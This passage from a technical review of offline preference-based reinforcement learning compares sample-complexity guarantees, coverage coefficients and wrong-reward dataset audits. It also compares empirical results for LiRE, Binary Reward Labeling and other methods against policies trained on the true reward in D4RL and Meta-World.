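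With enough rounds and exact function classes, the shortfall from the best return is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough. Ren and Xie also prove that, when $C$ is at most 2, some problems require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories from any algorithm. Their hard problem is a simple chain with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions.

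For step rewards, the paper cites an earlier lower bound of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ and attributes the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one score. A lower bound shows only that at least this many trajectories are needed, so the gap is exactly $H$ only if some algorithm attains the bound for step rewards. In this comparison, step rewards also reduce only the number of trajectories, not the number of labels. Each trajectory with step rewards has $H$ labels, so $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories contain $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels, the same order as the number of whole-trajectory scores.

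The learner needs so much data partly because the scores are noisy. A ten-step trajectory with a return of 3 may receive a score of 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, which is correct on average, but a single such score gives little information about the return. If the scores in the chain problem were exact sums of fixed rewards, the learner could find the better action at each step by solving linear equations from $H+1$ suitable trajectories. The lower bound is therefore a poor guide to experiments in which a program adds up the true rewards exactly.

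### From scores to preferences

To handle preferences, Ren and Xie replace the squared error with the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy loss and leave the rest of the algorithm as it was. Squared regression becomes logistic regression. They assume the Bradley-Terry model with each difference in return multiplied by a known $\gamma$, which here measures how consistent the labeller is and is not a discount factor. The two trajectories in each pair are independent draws from the behaviour policy. With $n$ pairs, the leading term of the guarantee is

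$$\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{\alpha}}\; H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is $\gamma^2/2$ times the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take over all possible differences in return, and $p$ is the preference probability. The form is the same as for scores, and Ren and Xie treat the factor in front as a constant of the preference model.

That constant can be large. With $\gamma = 1$ and ten-step episodes, returns can differ by as much as 10, so $p(1-p)$ can be as small as 0.000045, which makes the constant about 210. The number of pairs grows with the square of the constant, so the guarantee requires about 44,000 times as many pairs as the leading term alone implies.

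*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) has a similar constant, $\kappa$, the reciprocal of the smallest slope of the curve that turns return differences into probabilities. The number of pairs its guarantee requires grows with $\kappa^2$, which for the Bradley-Terry model is roughly $e^{2r_{\max}}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. The table shows how fast both multipliers grow at $\gamma = 1$. It doesn't show which method is better, because the rest of the two guarantees differs.

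| Largest return difference | Preference probability at that difference | Multiplier on pairs, Ren and Xie | Multiplier on pairs, Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 20 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 302 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 44,000 | 485 million |

These are upper bounds on the number of pairs required, so a learner may need fewer. They also assume the worst case, in which the important comparisons are those with the widest gaps. In a dataset with many close pairs, the labels contain far more information about the size of the gaps than the constants imply.

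A less consistent labeller can improve the guarantee. Setting $\gamma = 1/H$ in Ren and Xie's formula keeps every preference probability between 0.27 and 0.73 and makes the factor about $3.2H$, so it grows linearly with episode length instead of exponentially.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) shows that preference and reward labels differ little when the learner can ask for more labels. The learner repeatedly requests a comparison between each new trajectory and a fixed baseline, converts the share of wins into an approximate return, and passes the result to an ordinary reward-based algorithm that tolerates small errors. For preferences that no reward function can explain, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the paper reduces the problem to finding an equilibrium of a game between policies.

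The number of answers needed depends heavily on the choice of baseline. By the usual formula for sampling error, measuring a return difference of 1 to within about 0.1 takes about 500 answers, while measuring a difference of 10 with the same precision takes about 2.2 million. An offline learner with a fixed set of labels cannot choose its baseline or repeat the question, so the reduction does not carry over directly.

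### Coverage for comparisons

Zhan and colleagues allow more general rewards than Ren and Xie do, including rewards that depend on a whole trajectory rather than on separate steps. Their algorithm finds the reward function that best fits the preferences, keeps every candidate that fits almost as well, and selects the policy with the best worst-case value over these candidates. It subtracts the average return of a reference set of trajectories from each value, because comparisons do not determine the level of any single return. Zhan and colleagues assume that the candidates are bounded and include the true reward, and that the learner knows the curve linking return differences to preferences. The basic version also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. An extension estimates them, which adds another error term. The exact planning step is computationally hard in general.

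Their coverage coefficient concerns differences. For a pair of trajectories, let $e_r$ be the error in the return difference that a candidate reward $r$ predicts. The coefficient is

$$C_r = \max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target, reference}}\left[e_r\right]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded pairs}}\left[e_r^2\right]}}\right\}$$

The numerator of $C_r$ is a reward function's average error in comparing the target policy with the reference trajectories, and the denominator is its typical error on the recorded pairs. $C_r$ is large if some reward function fits the recorded comparisons well but has a large error on the target policy. The number of pairs needed grows with $C_r^2\kappa^2/\varepsilon^2$ and with the logarithm of the size of the reward class.

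In the worst case, $C_r^2$ is as large as the coverage ratio for whole trajectories, which can be far larger than the ratio for single steps. If the behaviour policy takes the right action half the time at each of 20 steps, the ratio is 2 for any one step but $2^{20}$, or about a million, for the complete correct trajectory.

Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage of steps is not enough in general. A two-step version of their example has one state and two actions, left and right. Half the recordings go left and then right, and the other half go right and then left. Under one reward function, each left step earns 1 and each right step earns 0. Under the other, the values are reversed. Every recording has a return of 1 under both functions, so each comparison is equally likely to favor either recording, and no number of comparisons can distinguish the functions. The best policy goes left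 twice under one function and right twice under the other, and any policy falls short of the best return by at least 1 under one of them.

Step rewards would resolve this ambiguity after a single recording. Whole-trajectory scores would not, because every trajectory scores 1. The information is therefore lost by summing the steps, not by comparing trajectories. Comparing single steps would also resolve the ambiguity, which is a reason to use segments shorter than an episode.

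Ren and Xie's guarantees use coverage of steps and assume that one policy generated the data. That assumption appears to explain why the example doesn't contradict them. The example pools recordings from two policies, so the second action is always the opposite of the first. A single policy that chose left half the time at each step would also produce left-left and right-right, and comparing those two would show which action is better. Multi-task datasets usually pool recordings from policies with different goals, so the assumption needs checking there.

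A trajectory can also be judged by something other than the sum of its rewards. Ren and Xie consider a task that succeeds only if every step succeeds, with a label that records only whether the whole task succeeded. If each step has two possible actions, a random 20-step trajectory has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting every step right. They prove that a learner may need on the order of $2^H$ trajectories, even when $C$ is at most 2. Preferences derived from this label would be no more helpful, because almost every pair would be a tie between two failures. A person who preferred the attempt that got further would add information that the success label lacks.

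### The case for preferences over ratings

The results so far assume that scores are correct on average. Kaufmann and colleagues summarise a 2023 analysis by Ji and colleagues that instead assumes human ratings are biased, while comparisons follow the true reward with random noise. Under these assumptions, the ranking reverses and preferences are better than ratings for contextual bandits, which are problems with a single decision and no later consequences. More labels reduce the noise in either case, but they do not remove the bias in the ratings.

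The conclusion depends on the bias cancelling when a person compares two segments, as some biases do. Suppose segments A and C have true returns of 2.2 and 1.2, a strict rater marks A down by 0.8, and a lenient rater marks C up by 0.8. The resulting ratings of 1.4 and 2.0 put the segments in the wrong order. If either rater compares the two segments directly, the same strictness or leniency applies to both, so the difference is still 1.0.

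Other biases remain in the comparison. If people like fast movements and so value C at 1.5 more than its true return, they will see C as better than A by 0.5 and choose A only 38 per cent of the time. Collecting more comparisons makes the learner more certain of the wrong answer. Ratings would contain the same error.

This is therefore an argument for preferences when raters use the scale differently or their ratings drift over time. A small calibration study could check for this by having several people rate and compare the same segments. The argument does not apply to benchmark rewards that a program computes, because those are correct by definition.

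### Labels based on advantages

The guarantees for trajectory preferences all assume that people compare returns. Labels based on advantages contain different information, and a short calculation shows what it is. With no discounting and no randomness in the environment, the advantage under the best policy is $A^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. Adding this up along a segment cancels all the intermediate values:

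$$\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

The sum of advantages is the return of the segment plus the change in the return the best policy could still achieve. Suppose the reward is $-1$ for every step until the drawer is open, and two segments both begin four steps from that goal. In the first, the arm pulls twice and ends two steps away. In the second, it moves away and ends six steps from the goal. Both segments have a return of $-2$, but the sums of advantages are 0 and $-4$, so a labeller who compares advantages prefers the first segment 98 per cent of the time.

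A learner with reward labels can reach the same conclusion only by working out how many steps remain from each end point. This requires recordings that continue from those points and an algorithm that passes value back through them. Whoever produced the advantage labels has already done this work, so those labels contain information about the environment and the best policy as well as the reward.

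Zhan and colleagues show that comparing actions makes learning easier. A labeller sees one state and two actions, and prefers the action with the higher $Q^*$. The algorithm fits an advantage function to these preferences and takes the action with the highest advantage in each state, with no planning and no model of the transitions. The labelled states must include those the best policy visits, and the pairs must cover both its actions and the alternatives. The true advantage function must be among the functions the algorithm can fit, and near-ties between the best action and another must be rare. If there is always a clear gap between them, the number of comparisons needed grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

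The exponential constant now depends on the largest advantage rather than the largest return. In an episode of 100 steps, returns may differ by 100, but if the arm can recover from any single mistake after losing only 2 in return, $\kappa$ is about 9.5. The benefit disappears if some mistakes are irreversible, because breaking the handle at the first step could lose the arm nearly the whole return.

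A reward model trained on such labels for equal-length segments recovers the advantages only up to a constant per step, so summing its outputs over episodes of different lengths can again make a robot delay or stop early. *Contrastive Preference Learning* avoids this by replacing advantages with log-probabilities, which fixes the constant because the probabilities of all actions in a state must sum to 1.

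The source of the labels matters when preferences appear to beat rewards. *Contrastive Preference Learning*, for example, uses labels derived from an expert's advantages in its Meta-World tests. If a learner with such labels outperformed one trained offline on the true reward, the expert's knowledge could explain the result, rather than a benefit of comparing segments. A fairer test would also give the expert's advantages, as numbers, to a learner that does not use comparisons. Any remaining difference would come from the form of the label.

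## How close do preference-trained policies come to reward-trained ones?

In a 2024 test on eight simulated robot-arm tasks, policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 86.1 per cent of episodes on average. With 1,000 preference labels per task, the average was 43.8 per cent for an ordinary reward model and 82.9 per cent for a method that arranges segments into ranked lists. The gap therefore depends heavily on the preference method, and it also depends on the dataset. On datasets where training with every reward set to zero works as well as training with the true rewards, a preference-trained policy can match the reward-trained one without learning anything from its labels.

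### The wrong-reward test

Training on rewards known to be wrong can identify such datasets. Shin and colleagues did this in 2023 with 17 D4RL datasets and three random seeds. Their main results use advantage-weighted regression, an offline algorithm that copies recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high advantage. When every reward is zero, every advantage is also zero, so the algorithm copies all actions equally. The table shows the returns on five of these datasets.

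| Dataset | True rewards | Zero reward | Constant reward | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 44.8 | 86.3% |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| hopper-expert | 571.7 | 427.6 | 617.2 | 18.3 | 0.0% |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 4,138.2 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 | −285.8 | 4.6% |

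The constant is the average true reward in the dataset. The last column measures how much worse a policy does without the true rewards:

$$100 \times \frac{\max\left(J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{best}},\ 0\right)}{J_{\text{true}} - J_{\text{worst}}}$$

Here $J_{\text{true}}$ is the return with true rewards, and $J_{\text{best}}$ and $J_{\text{worst}}$ are the highest and lowest of the other three returns. On maze2d-medium, the degradation is $(134.6-44.8)/(134.6-30.5)$, or 86.3 per cent. On hopper-medium, a constant reward gave a higher return than the true reward, so the degradation is zero.

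The "random" column probably shows the return of a random policy rather than of a policy trained on random rewards, because its value is the same across all five halfcheetah datasets and across all five hopper datasets. If so, the best score from a wrong reward on maze2d-medium is 34.5, not 44.8, which further strengthens the case for using that dataset.

Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a degradation of about 20 per cent or more, which left five of the 17: the two mazes, a traffic-merging task, recordings of a randomly moving halfcheetah (a two-legged running robot) and one set of kitchen tasks. The kitchen results are hard to interpret because the scores are all 0.5 or less and are given to only one decimal place.

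A low degradation can also mean that the algorithm made poor use of the true rewards. With true rewards on halfcheetah, advantage-weighted regression had a return of 4,096 when trained on medium-quality recordings but only 467.8 when trained on expert ones. The test's result therefore depends on both the dataset and the algorithm, and researchers need to repeat the test when they change either.

The same paper shows that a small gap can be misleading. Shin and colleagues trained policies on scripted preferences between randomly chosen pairs and rescaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 and the reward-trained policy 100. On maze2d-medium, the preference-trained policy scored 71.6, while training with zero rewards gave about −11, so the preferences were useful. On hopper-medium, the preference-trained policy scored 90.4, but training with a constant reward gave about 104. Policies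 trained on preferences between random pairs averaged 87 across the five datasets that passed the test and 94 across the other eleven with results.

### The survival instinct

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* why wrong rewards can produce good policies. They trained five offline algorithms on three kinds of wrong reward: zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true rewards with their signs reversed. On several Hopper datasets, the policies did better than the recorded behaviour, and a few did better than policies trained on the true reward.

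Pessimism and narrow data together cause this. A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls. For the wrong-reward runs, Li and colleagues removed the steps that mark a fall as the end of the episode, so the learner has no data on what follows a fall. Pessimism assigns low values to anything outside the data, so the learner learns behaviour that stays within the data for a long time, which for Hopper means staying upright. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

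Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the algorithm assigns a reward of −1 to every step after a recording ends, for a discounted total of −10. If all recorded rewards are zero, a recording that stops after 5 steps has a value of −5.9 at its start, while one that lasts 50 steps has a value of −0.05. Training therefore favors the longer recording, even though the rewards contain no information about falling.

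Reversed rewards require a more pessimistic assumption about rewards outside the data. If every recorded step has a reward of −1, both recordings have a value of −10, so the values don't favor either one. If the assumed reward outside the data is −2, the shorter recording has a value of −15.9 and the longer one −10.1, so the longer one is again better.

Li and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let $\tilde r$ be the wrong reward, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 for state-action pairs that never occur in the data distribution and 0 for the others. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

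$$\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\tilde r} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^{\pi}_{c} \le 0$$

where both values are measured from the starting states. The constraint requires the policy never to leave the data. If every policy that nearly solves this problem also does well on the true reward, the wrong reward does no harm. Li and colleagues say that such a dataset has a positive bias. The proof assumes that the data include the states and actions of the best policy.

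Positive bias can arise in several ways:

- In hopper-medium, the score of a recording is almost proportional to its length, so staying upright is nearly the same as doing well.
- In expert recordings, the only way to stay within the data is to act like the expert.
- In tasks with a goal, data collectors often stop failed attempts at a time limit but treat a success as a state in which the robot can stay forever. The successful recordings then count as the longest.

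The third kind affects some Meta-World data. Li and colleagues made a dataset of 110 recordings for each of 15 tasks, ten from a scripted expert and 100 from the same expert with noise added to its actions. When trained on these data with wrong rewards, two of the algorithms generally did at least as well as plain copying, and clearly better in a number of tasks, such as pushing an object. A Meta-World result therefore doesn't necessarily show that the labels mattered.

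All halfcheetah recordings last 1,000 steps, so survival gives no advantage. In most cases, policies trained with wrong rewards did no better than the recorded behaviour or a policy that copied it. Degradation can still be low when training with the true rewards improves little on copying, which may explain the 4.6 per cent for halfcheetah-medium-replay.

### Varied and multi-task data

The survival instinct does not help much when there are many ways to stay within the data. The medium-replay datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot, contain recordings from many policies, good and bad. Li and colleagues found that policies trained on wrong rewards generally did worse on these datasets than policies trained on the true reward. More varied data can therefore make a learner more dependent on good labels, even though it can also contain better behaviour to learn from.

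In a multi-task dataset of drawer and button recordings, an arm can stay within the data by opening the drawer or by pressing the button, and pessimism alone does not favour either. Shin and colleagues identify multi-task data and highly variable data, such as random behaviour, as the two settings in which reward learning is needed. Their evidence is the two mazes, where the policy is tested on reaching one fixed goal.

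Labels matter less if each recording comes with the name of its task and most attempts succeed, because a policy could then copy the recordings for the requested task. They matter more when many attempts fail or when the policy has to use recordings of one task to help learn another.

### Ranked lists of segments

*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) compares preferences with true rewards on data that had already been checked with wrong rewards. Its method, LiRE, uses ordinary comparisons, with ties allowed, chosen so that each new segment can be placed in a ranked list.

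The procedure is binary insertion, which repeatedly halves the part of the list where the new segment could belong. Suppose the list for the drawer task is B, C, A, from worst to best, and the new segment is D. The labeller first compares D with C, in the middle. If D is better, the labeller compares it with A. If D is worse than A, it goes between C and A. These two comparisons give three training pairs, because D must also be better than B. If the labeller calls D and C a tie, the two are grouped as equals.

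Ranking $M$ segments this way takes on the order of $M \log M$ comparisons and provides $M(M-1)/2$ pairs. Choi and colleagues started a new list after every 100 comparisons. On average, a list held about 47 segments in nine groups, and each comparison produced about 11 training pairs. With independent pairs, 100 comparisons would cover 200 segments but produce only 100 pairs. The lists therefore give more information about each segment but include fewer segments.

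The extra pairs follow logically from the answers, but they help the reward model learn how far apart two segments are. If A ranks above D and D above C, the model has to place A further above C than it places D. Ties also give information about distance. The labels came from a scripted labeller that compared 25-step segments by their true returns, which can range from 0 to 250, and called any difference below 12.5 a tie. A list with nine groups therefore resembles a rough nine-point rating. On one button task, raising the threshold to 25 produced more ties, and LiRE did about as well as independent pairs.

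Ties can also cause errors in the list. Segments with returns of 100, 110 and 120 can end up in one group because 110 ties with both others, even though 100 and 120 differ by more than the threshold.

LiRE also changes the preference model. Instead of the exponential in the Bradley-Terry model, it uses the predicted returns themselves:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{\hat R(\sigma^1)}{\hat R(\sigma^1) + \hat R(\sigma^0)}$$

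Each step's predicted reward lies between 0 and 2, so the returns are positive. Choi and colleagues call this the linear score function. It widens the differences in predicted return between good segments. Suppose three segments are ranked so that each beats the one below it with probability 0.8. From worst to best, their predicted returns could be 1, 4 and 16 with the linear score, while with the exponential score they would be evenly spaced at 0, 1.39 and 2.77.

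The linear score also changes which reward functions fit the labels equally well. Multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the probabilities the same, but adding a constant changes them. This made little difference to the final rewards in these experiments, because Choi and colleagues rescaled both learned and true rewards to run from 0 to 1 before training the policy.

### Results on eight Meta-World tasks

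The recordings for each task came from an online algorithm as it learned, up to the point where it succeeded in roughly half its attempts, so they range from clumsy to fairly good. Choi and colleagues trained a separate policy for each task with implicit Q-learning, using six random seeds, and averaged the success rates of the last five policies saved during training. The table shows results with 1,000 comparisons per task and the zero-reward check. The means are calculated from the eight tasks.

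| Task | True reward | Zero reward | Ordinary reward model | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| button-press-topdown | 88.3% | 12.1% | 9.3% | 83.1% |
| box-close | 93.4% | 0.5% | 17.1% | 89.1% |
| dial-turn | 75.4% | 16.1% | 59.1% | 76.9% |
| sweep | 98.3% | 0.2% | 90.8% | 75.9% |
| button-press-topdown-wall | 56.3% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 81.5% |
| sweep-into | 78.8% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 57.7% |
| drawer-open | 100.0% | 25.7% | 96.5% | 99.7% |
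| lever-pull | 98.5% | 1.3% | 50.9% | 99.5% |
| **Mean** | **86.1%** | **10.3%** | **43.8%** | **82.9%** |

These datasets clearly pass the wrong-reward test. Policies trained on random rewards averaged 9.4 per cent and those trained on reversed rewards averaged 0.3 per cent, so a policy needs useful labels to do well on them.

The ordinary reward model's results varied widely by task. It came within four points of the true reward on drawer-open, but did about as well as zero rewards on both button tasks and on sweep-into. Several other preference methods did worse on average: Preference Transformer averaged 39 per cent, Inverse Preference Learning 30 per cent and Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization 16 per cent. SeqRank, an earlier method that builds much shorter ranked lists, did better than the ordinary reward model, averaging 54 per cent.

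LiRE's mean is only 3.2 points below that of the true reward, but the gap varies widely between tasks. LiRE was 25 points ahead on button-press-topdown-wall, where the arm must reach past a wall to press a button from above, and more than 20 points behind on sweep and sweep-into. Without the wall task, the gap between the means grows to about seven points, with 90.4 per cent for the true reward and 83.1 per cent for LiRE. On sweep, LiRE also did worse than the ordinary reward model, but a version that trained on whole rankings instead of pairs scored 99.1 per cent, so the comparisons contained enough information to learn the task.

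### How much of the gain comes from the lists?

LiRE differs from the ordinary reward model in both its labels and its score function, and the amount of training also affects the results. Choi and colleagues tested most combinations of these three factors with 500 comparisons per task. The table gives the mean success rate over the eight tasks. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs.

| Comparisons | Score function | 300 epochs | 5,000 epochs |
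|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pairs | Exponential | 40.4% | 56.7% |
| Independent pairs | Linear | 53.7% | Not reported |
| Ranked lists | Exponential | 45.9% | 74.6% |
| Ranked lists | Linear | 74.8% | 81.0% |

At 300 epochs, the lists alone add about 6 points and the linear score alone adds 13, but together they add 34. With longer training, the lists add 18 points even with the exponential score. (The 81.0 is less certain, because the two button tasks have identical entries in the published results, possibly through a copying error.)

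The main comparison used 300 epochs, which probably put the ordinary reward model at a disadvantage. Each update processed up to 512 pairs, so 500 independent pairs gave only one update per epoch, or about 300 in total. The ranked lists supply about 11 times as many pairs, and so about 11 times as many updates. With 5,000 epochs, the ordinary model reached 56.7 per cent from 500 comparisons. It had reached 43.8 per cent from 1,000 comparisons with 300 epochs, so that figure understates what independent pairs can achieve. LiRE still leads by 24 points after the longer training.

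Longer lists also helped when the number of comparisons stayed at 500. With the linear score, success on button-press-topdown rose from 36.9 per cent with independent pairs to 67.2 per cent with five lists and 77.7 per cent with a single list. But each question depends on the previous answer, so several people cannot easily build one list at the same time. LiRE also cannot turn an existing collection of independent pairs into full lists without more comparisons.

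### When preferences do better than the true reward

On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE outperformed training on the true reward by more than chance would likely explain, even though its scripted preference labels contain no information that the true reward lacks. LiRE scored 81.5 per cent (standard deviation 10.0), compared with 56.3 per cent (standard deviation 6.3) for the true reward.

This may be partly because Meta-World's hand-written reward also includes credit for partial progress, so the policy with the highest return need not have the highest success rate.

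The training settings may also have lowered the reward-trained policy's performance. For both the true reward and the learned ones, Choi and colleagues used implicit Q-learning settings that came from simulated walking robots. The algorithm weights a recorded action with advantage $A$ by $\exp(\beta A)$, and $\beta$ was 3 throughout. An advantage of 0.2 gives a weight of 1.8, but stretching the rewards so that the advantage became 0.4 would raise the weight to 3.3. A learned reward that separates good actions more widely from bad ones thus has much the same effect as a larger $\beta$. Tuning $\beta$ for the true reward might produce the same improvement.

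The results on this task support that explanation. With ranked lists from 500 comparisons, the linear score reached a success rate of 79.1 per cent, while the exponential score reached only 1.3 per cent after 300 epochs and 36.8 per cent after 5,000. Only the linear score, which stretches high rewards, beat the true reward. A direct test would be to train a policy on the true reward stretched in the same way. If its success rate also rose to about 80 per cent, the benefit would come from the shape of the reward and not from the use of preferences.

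### Results on other data

LiRE fell further short of the true reward on a second kind of Meta-World data. For three tasks, Choi and colleagues combined expert recordings with random behaviour, noisy attempts and expert recordings of a different task. The mean success rate was 71.8 per cent with the true reward. With 1,000 comparisons, LiRE reached 47.4 per cent and the ordinary reward model 23.9 per cent. These datasets also passed the wrong-reward test. They resemble multi-task data more than the replay recordings do, but they differ from those recordings in other ways too, so the larger gap can't be attributed to the mixture of tasks alone.

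Results also varied on three simulated walking and hopping tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 500 comparisons each. LiRE achieved 98 per cent of the reward-trained policy's return on walker-walk, 63 per cent on hopper-hop and 41 per cent on humanoid-walk. On humanoid-walk, a policy trained on zero rewards already achieved 24 per cent, so LiRE closed less than a quarter of the gap between that policy and the reward-trained one.

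### Binary Reward Labeling

In *Binary Reward Labeling*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use a much simpler rule that doesn't require training a reward model. They give every step of a preferred segment a reward of +1 and every step of a rejected segment a reward of −1, then run a standard offline algorithm.

The rule is the exact solution in a narrow case, where rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and no state-action pair occurs twice in the labelled segments. Raising any reward in a preferred segment, or lowering any reward in a rejected one, then makes the observed preference more probable. The rewards that best fit the preferences are therefore 1 throughout preferred segments and −1 throughout rejected ones. This holds for any preference model in which a larger difference in return makes a preference more probable, so the rule does not depend on the exact function relating the two.

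If a segment appears in several pairs, its steps in effect get the average of its labels. On the drawer task, A wins both its comparisons, B loses both, and C wins one and loses one, so their steps have average rewards of +1, −1 and 0. C's good grip on the handle gets the same reward as its slip, so the offline algorithm has to learn the difference from other segments.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule on nine D4RL datasets with scripted preference labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model. The reward-trained policies used the same states and actions. The table averages the normalised scores over HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d.

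| Dataset type | True reward | Binary Reward Labeling | Reward model | Inverse Preference Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 78.7 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 52.7 |
| Medium-replay | 77.4 | 41.7 | 31.7 | 14.5 |
| Medium-expert | 98.9 | 99.9 | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| All nine | 85.0 | 65.2 | 56.2 | 39.0 |

The rule matches the true reward on the medium-expert data, but not in general. On the medium-replay data, it scored 61.7 on HalfCheetah, compared with 62.6 for the true reward, but only 28.5 on Hopper, compared with 94.1.

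The wrong-reward tests make the close results weaker evidence. The rule came close on four datasets. Shin and colleagues audited three of them and found degradation of 11.4, 4.6 and 1.2 per cent. The fourth, walker2d-medium-expert, belongs to a group in which Li and colleagues found that longer recordings usually have higher scores. Medium-expert data are also unusually easy to label, because they combine recordings from a mediocre policy and an expert. Labels that mostly distinguish between the two may be enough, since the learner can then copy the expert.

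Even so, the labels may have helped. On hopper-medium-expert, the rule scored 97.6, while the reward model scored 74.9 and Inverse Preference Learning 28.4, so the way a method used the labels affected the result. Li and colleagues also found that performance on halfcheetah-medium-expert fell as the rewards became less like the true ones. Xu and colleagues report no run of their own algorithms with zero reward, which would be the simplest way to measure how much the labels added.

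Hopper-medium-replay shows why such a run is needed. Its degradation in the audit was zero, but here training on the true reward worked far better than training on preferences. Advantage-weighted regression apparently gained little from the true rewards on that dataset, while the algorithm used by Xu and colleagues gained a lot.

The binary rule's advantage over the reward model may also come partly from the scale of its rewards. In tests where segments appeared in several pairs, the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected segments was 1.6 to 1.9 for the binary rule and 0.3 to 0.4 for the reward model. Xu and colleagues take the larger difference as a sign that the binary labels keep more of the information in the preferences, but multiplying the reward model's output by five would produce a similar difference without adding information. As with LiRE's linear score, a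 fair comparison would first adjust the rewards to the same scale or tune the offline algorithm for each set of rewards.

### A comparison from 2026

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model with four specialised parts and combines their outputs differently for each segment, so that the model can represent people who judge by different standards. The paper compares this model with other preference methods on six walking datasets, two mazes and five Meta-World tasks, using human labels, implicit Q-learning and five random seeds. The model had the highest average score in each of the three groups, although no method was best on every task.

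The baselines were an ordinary reward model, a transformer and a method that filters out unreliable labels. None of them was trained on the true reward, so the results rank the reward models but do not show how close the resulting policies come to a reward-trained one. Four of the six walking datasets are HalfCheetah and Hopper sets that fell below the 20 per cent threshold in the 2023 audit. A zero-reward baseline would show whether the differences between reward models on those datasets are large compared with the total effect of the labels.

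## How many labels does each kind of supervision need?

Offline benchmarks attach a reward to every recorded step, so a single maze dataset can have a million reward labels. Preference methods use far fewer, from about ten comparisons to a few thousand. These counts are hard to compare because each preference comparison covers many steps but yields only one label, and a program can compute a million rewards with almost no extra work once someone has written the formula. Comparing them fairly also requires knowing how much footage people watch and how long they take.

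### Labels, steps and time

Suppose a labeller compares 500 pairs of 25-step segments. The pairs contain at most 25,000 different steps, and fewer if any segments repeat. The labeller's answers contain at most 500 bits, where one bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both options are equally likely. If the labeller can also call a tie, each answer contains at most $\log_2 3$ bits, or about 1.58, so the total is at most about 790 bits.

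Most preference labels provide less than the maximum of one bit. If a reward model already predicts a label with 95 per cent confidence, the label adds only 0.29 bits on average. Noise lowers the amount further. When the better segment wins only 73 per cent of the time, a learner with no prior opinion gains about 0.16 bits from one label about which segment is better, so it needs at least six labels to gain one bit.

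Reward labels can be just as redundant. In the D4RL mazes, the reward depends only on the distance to a fixed goal, so the goal's two coordinates determine all one million labels. A small number of comparisons may be enough to learn such a reward, but this is weak evidence about how many are needed for rewards that depend on many things.

Labelling time depends on how much footage people have to watch. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. At that length, 500 comparisons mean 1,000 clips, or 17 to 33 minutes of footage if the labeller watches them one after another. Replays and hard decisions add to this. A reward formula requires no viewing, but someone has to write and test it. Scoring 25,000 steps by hand requires 25,000 numbers, although drawing a reward curve over a recording is much quicker than typing each one.

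### Choosing which pairs to label

Choosing more informative pairs to label can reduce the number of labels needed if most answers are predictable. Shin and colleagues tested this with scripted labels and advantage-weighted regression. On the mazes, they trained several reward models on five random pairs, then repeatedly searched the dataset for the most informative pair, obtained its label and retrained the models.

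They compared two measures of how informative a pair is. Ensemble disagreement lets each reward model vote for one segment. If a fraction $p$ votes for the first segment, the score is $p(1-p)$, which is highest when the vote is evenly split. Information gain also considers how confident the models are:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that model $i$ gives to the first segment winning, $\bar p$ is the average over the $M$ models, and $H$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits. Disagreement gives the same score to a pair where half the models give a probability of 0.99 and half give 0.01, and to a pair where half give 0.51 and half give 0.49. The gain is 0.92 bits for the first pair but almost zero for the second, because every model's probability for the second pair is close to 0.5.

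The table shows results on the five datasets that passed the wrong-reward test, again scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the reward-trained policy scores 100.

| Dataset | Random pairs | Ensemble disagreement | Ensemble information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| maze2d-umaze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 |
| maze2d-medium | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 |
| flow-merge-random | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 |
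| kitchen-complete | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 |

On maze2d-umaze, 15 comparisons were enough to reach 93.5 per cent of the true-reward score on this scale. The figure of 15 comes from the paper's text, but a table caption implies ten. The halfcheetah runs used 50 initial pairs and ten more in each round.

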